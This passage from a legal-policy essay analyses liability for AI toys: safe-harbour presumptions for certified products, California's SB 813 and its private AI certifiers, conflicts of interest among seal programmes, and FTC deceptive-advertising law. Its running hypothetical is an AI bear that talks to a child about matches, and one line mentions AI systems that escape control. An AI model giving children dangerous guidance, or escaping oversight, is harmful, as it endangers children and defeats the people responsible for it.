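| Condition of sale | Nothing for this bear; an uncertified one would have been illegal to sell | The maker |
| Presumption that the maker took proper care | The parents must produce evidence to overcome it | The maker if they succeed, the family if they don't |
| Protection from liability | The maker shows that the certificate was valid, and the claim ends | The family, unless it can sue someone else |

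American product safety law already follows the second row. The Consumer Product Safety Act provides that complying with a federal safety rule doesn't relieve a company of liability under state law. A maker whose bear passed every physical test can still owe damages if an eye comes off and a child chokes on it.

The third row assumes that lawmakers extend the presumption to claims for damages. The EU's presumption of conformity mainly affects what authorities may demand of a product and doesn't by itself defeat an injured person's claim.

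A presumption can decide who pays even if it is easy to overcome in theory. Suppose that without it the parents would have a 90 per cent chance of winning and would spend $10,000 on the case. They would recover $36,000 on average, so suing would make sense. The presumption lowers their chance of winning to 50 per cent and raises their costs to $30,000, because they now need experts to examine the bear's model and the logs. Their average recovery falls to $20,000, which is less than the case costs, so a sensible family would give up. In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers even if it wins.

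Protection from liability also weakens the maker's financial incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose it expects ten such burns a year, costing $400,000 in total, and a better filter would prevent half of them for $150,000. If the maker has to pay for the injuries, the filter is worth buying because it saves $200,000 in damages, but that saving disappears if the certificate protects the maker. Apart from reputation and conscience, the maker then has a reason to buy the filter only if the bear would fail the test without it.

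Under this arrangement, the pass mark has to provide all the incentive to take care that fear of lawsuits provided before. It may not be enough, because the test can easily miss rare failures.

### Private bodies that could shield AI developers

California has considered such a shield for AI in general. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney, who later co-authored the toy ban, introduced SB 813. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have written their own plans for reducing risk, certified AI models and applications against them, and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have raised as a defence that the system was certified when the harm occurred.

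The design addresses some problems. Developers can't predict how much care a jury will expect of them, because nobody has defined reasonable care for a system that can say almost anything. A certificate would give them a defined standard to meet. Private bodies can hire specialists and rewrite a test in weeks, while legislatures take years. Because joining is voluntary, the law has to give companies a reason to join. A company that would fight a law forcing it to open its models and logs to an outside examiner might agree to do so in return for protection from lawsuits.

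The certifiers would have the same conflict of interest as privacy seal programmes, because they would compete for fees from developers who prefer the easiest test that still gives them legal protection. Under SB 813 the attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation, but the FTC has a similar power over COPPA programmes and has seldom removed one.

When a system can change after certification, a shield that depends on whether the product was certified at the moment of injury gives the maker a reason to keep the certificate in force, and perhaps to report a changed model late. If the bear was certified in January and altered in March, its maker would still be shielded in April unless somebody had suspended the certificate.

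SB 813 was also aimed at bigger dangers than a burned hand. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, manipulative persuasion and AI systems that escape control. A certificate based on those risks might not cover everyday hazards such as burns, but the defence in the original bill applied to injuries generally.

Lawmakers could keep most of the benefit with a narrower shield. It could cover only the failures that the certifier tested for, and lapse if the maker changes the model without telling the certifier or ignores a complaint. It could also block punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the victim's losses, but leave the $40,000 for treatment payable. Alternatively, certifiers could share the liability, as Edelman proposed for web seals. A certifier that had to pay part of the damages for a child's burns would have a reason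 to check how often the bear talks about matches. Certifiers would also charge more, and some might refuse to assess open-ended toys at all, though their refusal would be useful information about those toys.

### Advertising a privacy seal as proof of safety

Consumer law already limits what a maker can say about a seal. The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers are responsible for what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, and they must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A true statement can therefore be deceptive. For example, "Our bear holds a children's privacy seal" is harmless on a page about data, but under the heading "Is it safe to let my child talk to it?" it suggests that somebody has checked the conversation.

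The FTC's Green Guides, its advice on environmental advertising, warn that a green seal that doesn't make its basis clear is likely to suggest a general environmental benefit, which companies can hardly ever prove. The guides don't apply to toys, but the same reasoning easily extends to a badge with "kid" and "safe" in its name.

A case against a particular maker would be harder to win than this suggests. If the FTC challenged Miko for citing its kidSAFE seal as confirmation that its toys were "safe", the company could point to the basic safety rules that come with the seal. The FTC would have to show that parents understood "safe" to cover the robot's replies, probably with a survey. It would also have to show that kidSAFE's review gave Miko no reasonable basis for making that claim. This would depend on what the reviewers did, which the FTC could learn from the programme's records.

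In the existing cases about seals, the statement about the seal was simply untrue. TRUSTe claimed to recheck companies that it hadn't rechecked, and Miniclip claimed a membership that it had lost. In 2010 the FTC settled with ControlScan, a company that sold privacy and security seals to websites and, according to the FTC, did little or nothing to verify many of them. Using a genuine privacy seal to suggest that conversations with an AI are safe would be a newer kind of case.

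The closest complaint about AI toys so far came in March 2026, when US senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing age-inappropriate toys unfairly and deceptively (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). They relied on OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13. The same reasoning would apply to a seal, because in both cases a maker presents a toy as suitable for small children when the organisation it relies on, whether OpenAI or the certifier, has promised something narrower.

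Even a successful case would do little for the child with the burned hand. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. It gets an order against repeating the claim and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. State consumer laws often let buyers sue as well, but the natural remedy for a misleading advertisement is a refund of the toy's price. The parents might get back $120 for the bear and would still need an ordinary injury claim for the other $40,000.

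A certifier could prevent most of these disputes with a clause in its contract. kidSAFE, for example, could require members to print a notice beside the badge that reads, "This seal covers how this company handles your child's data. We did not test what the toy says." If the reviewers tested the toy's conversation, the notice could state how many conversations they tested and what they found.
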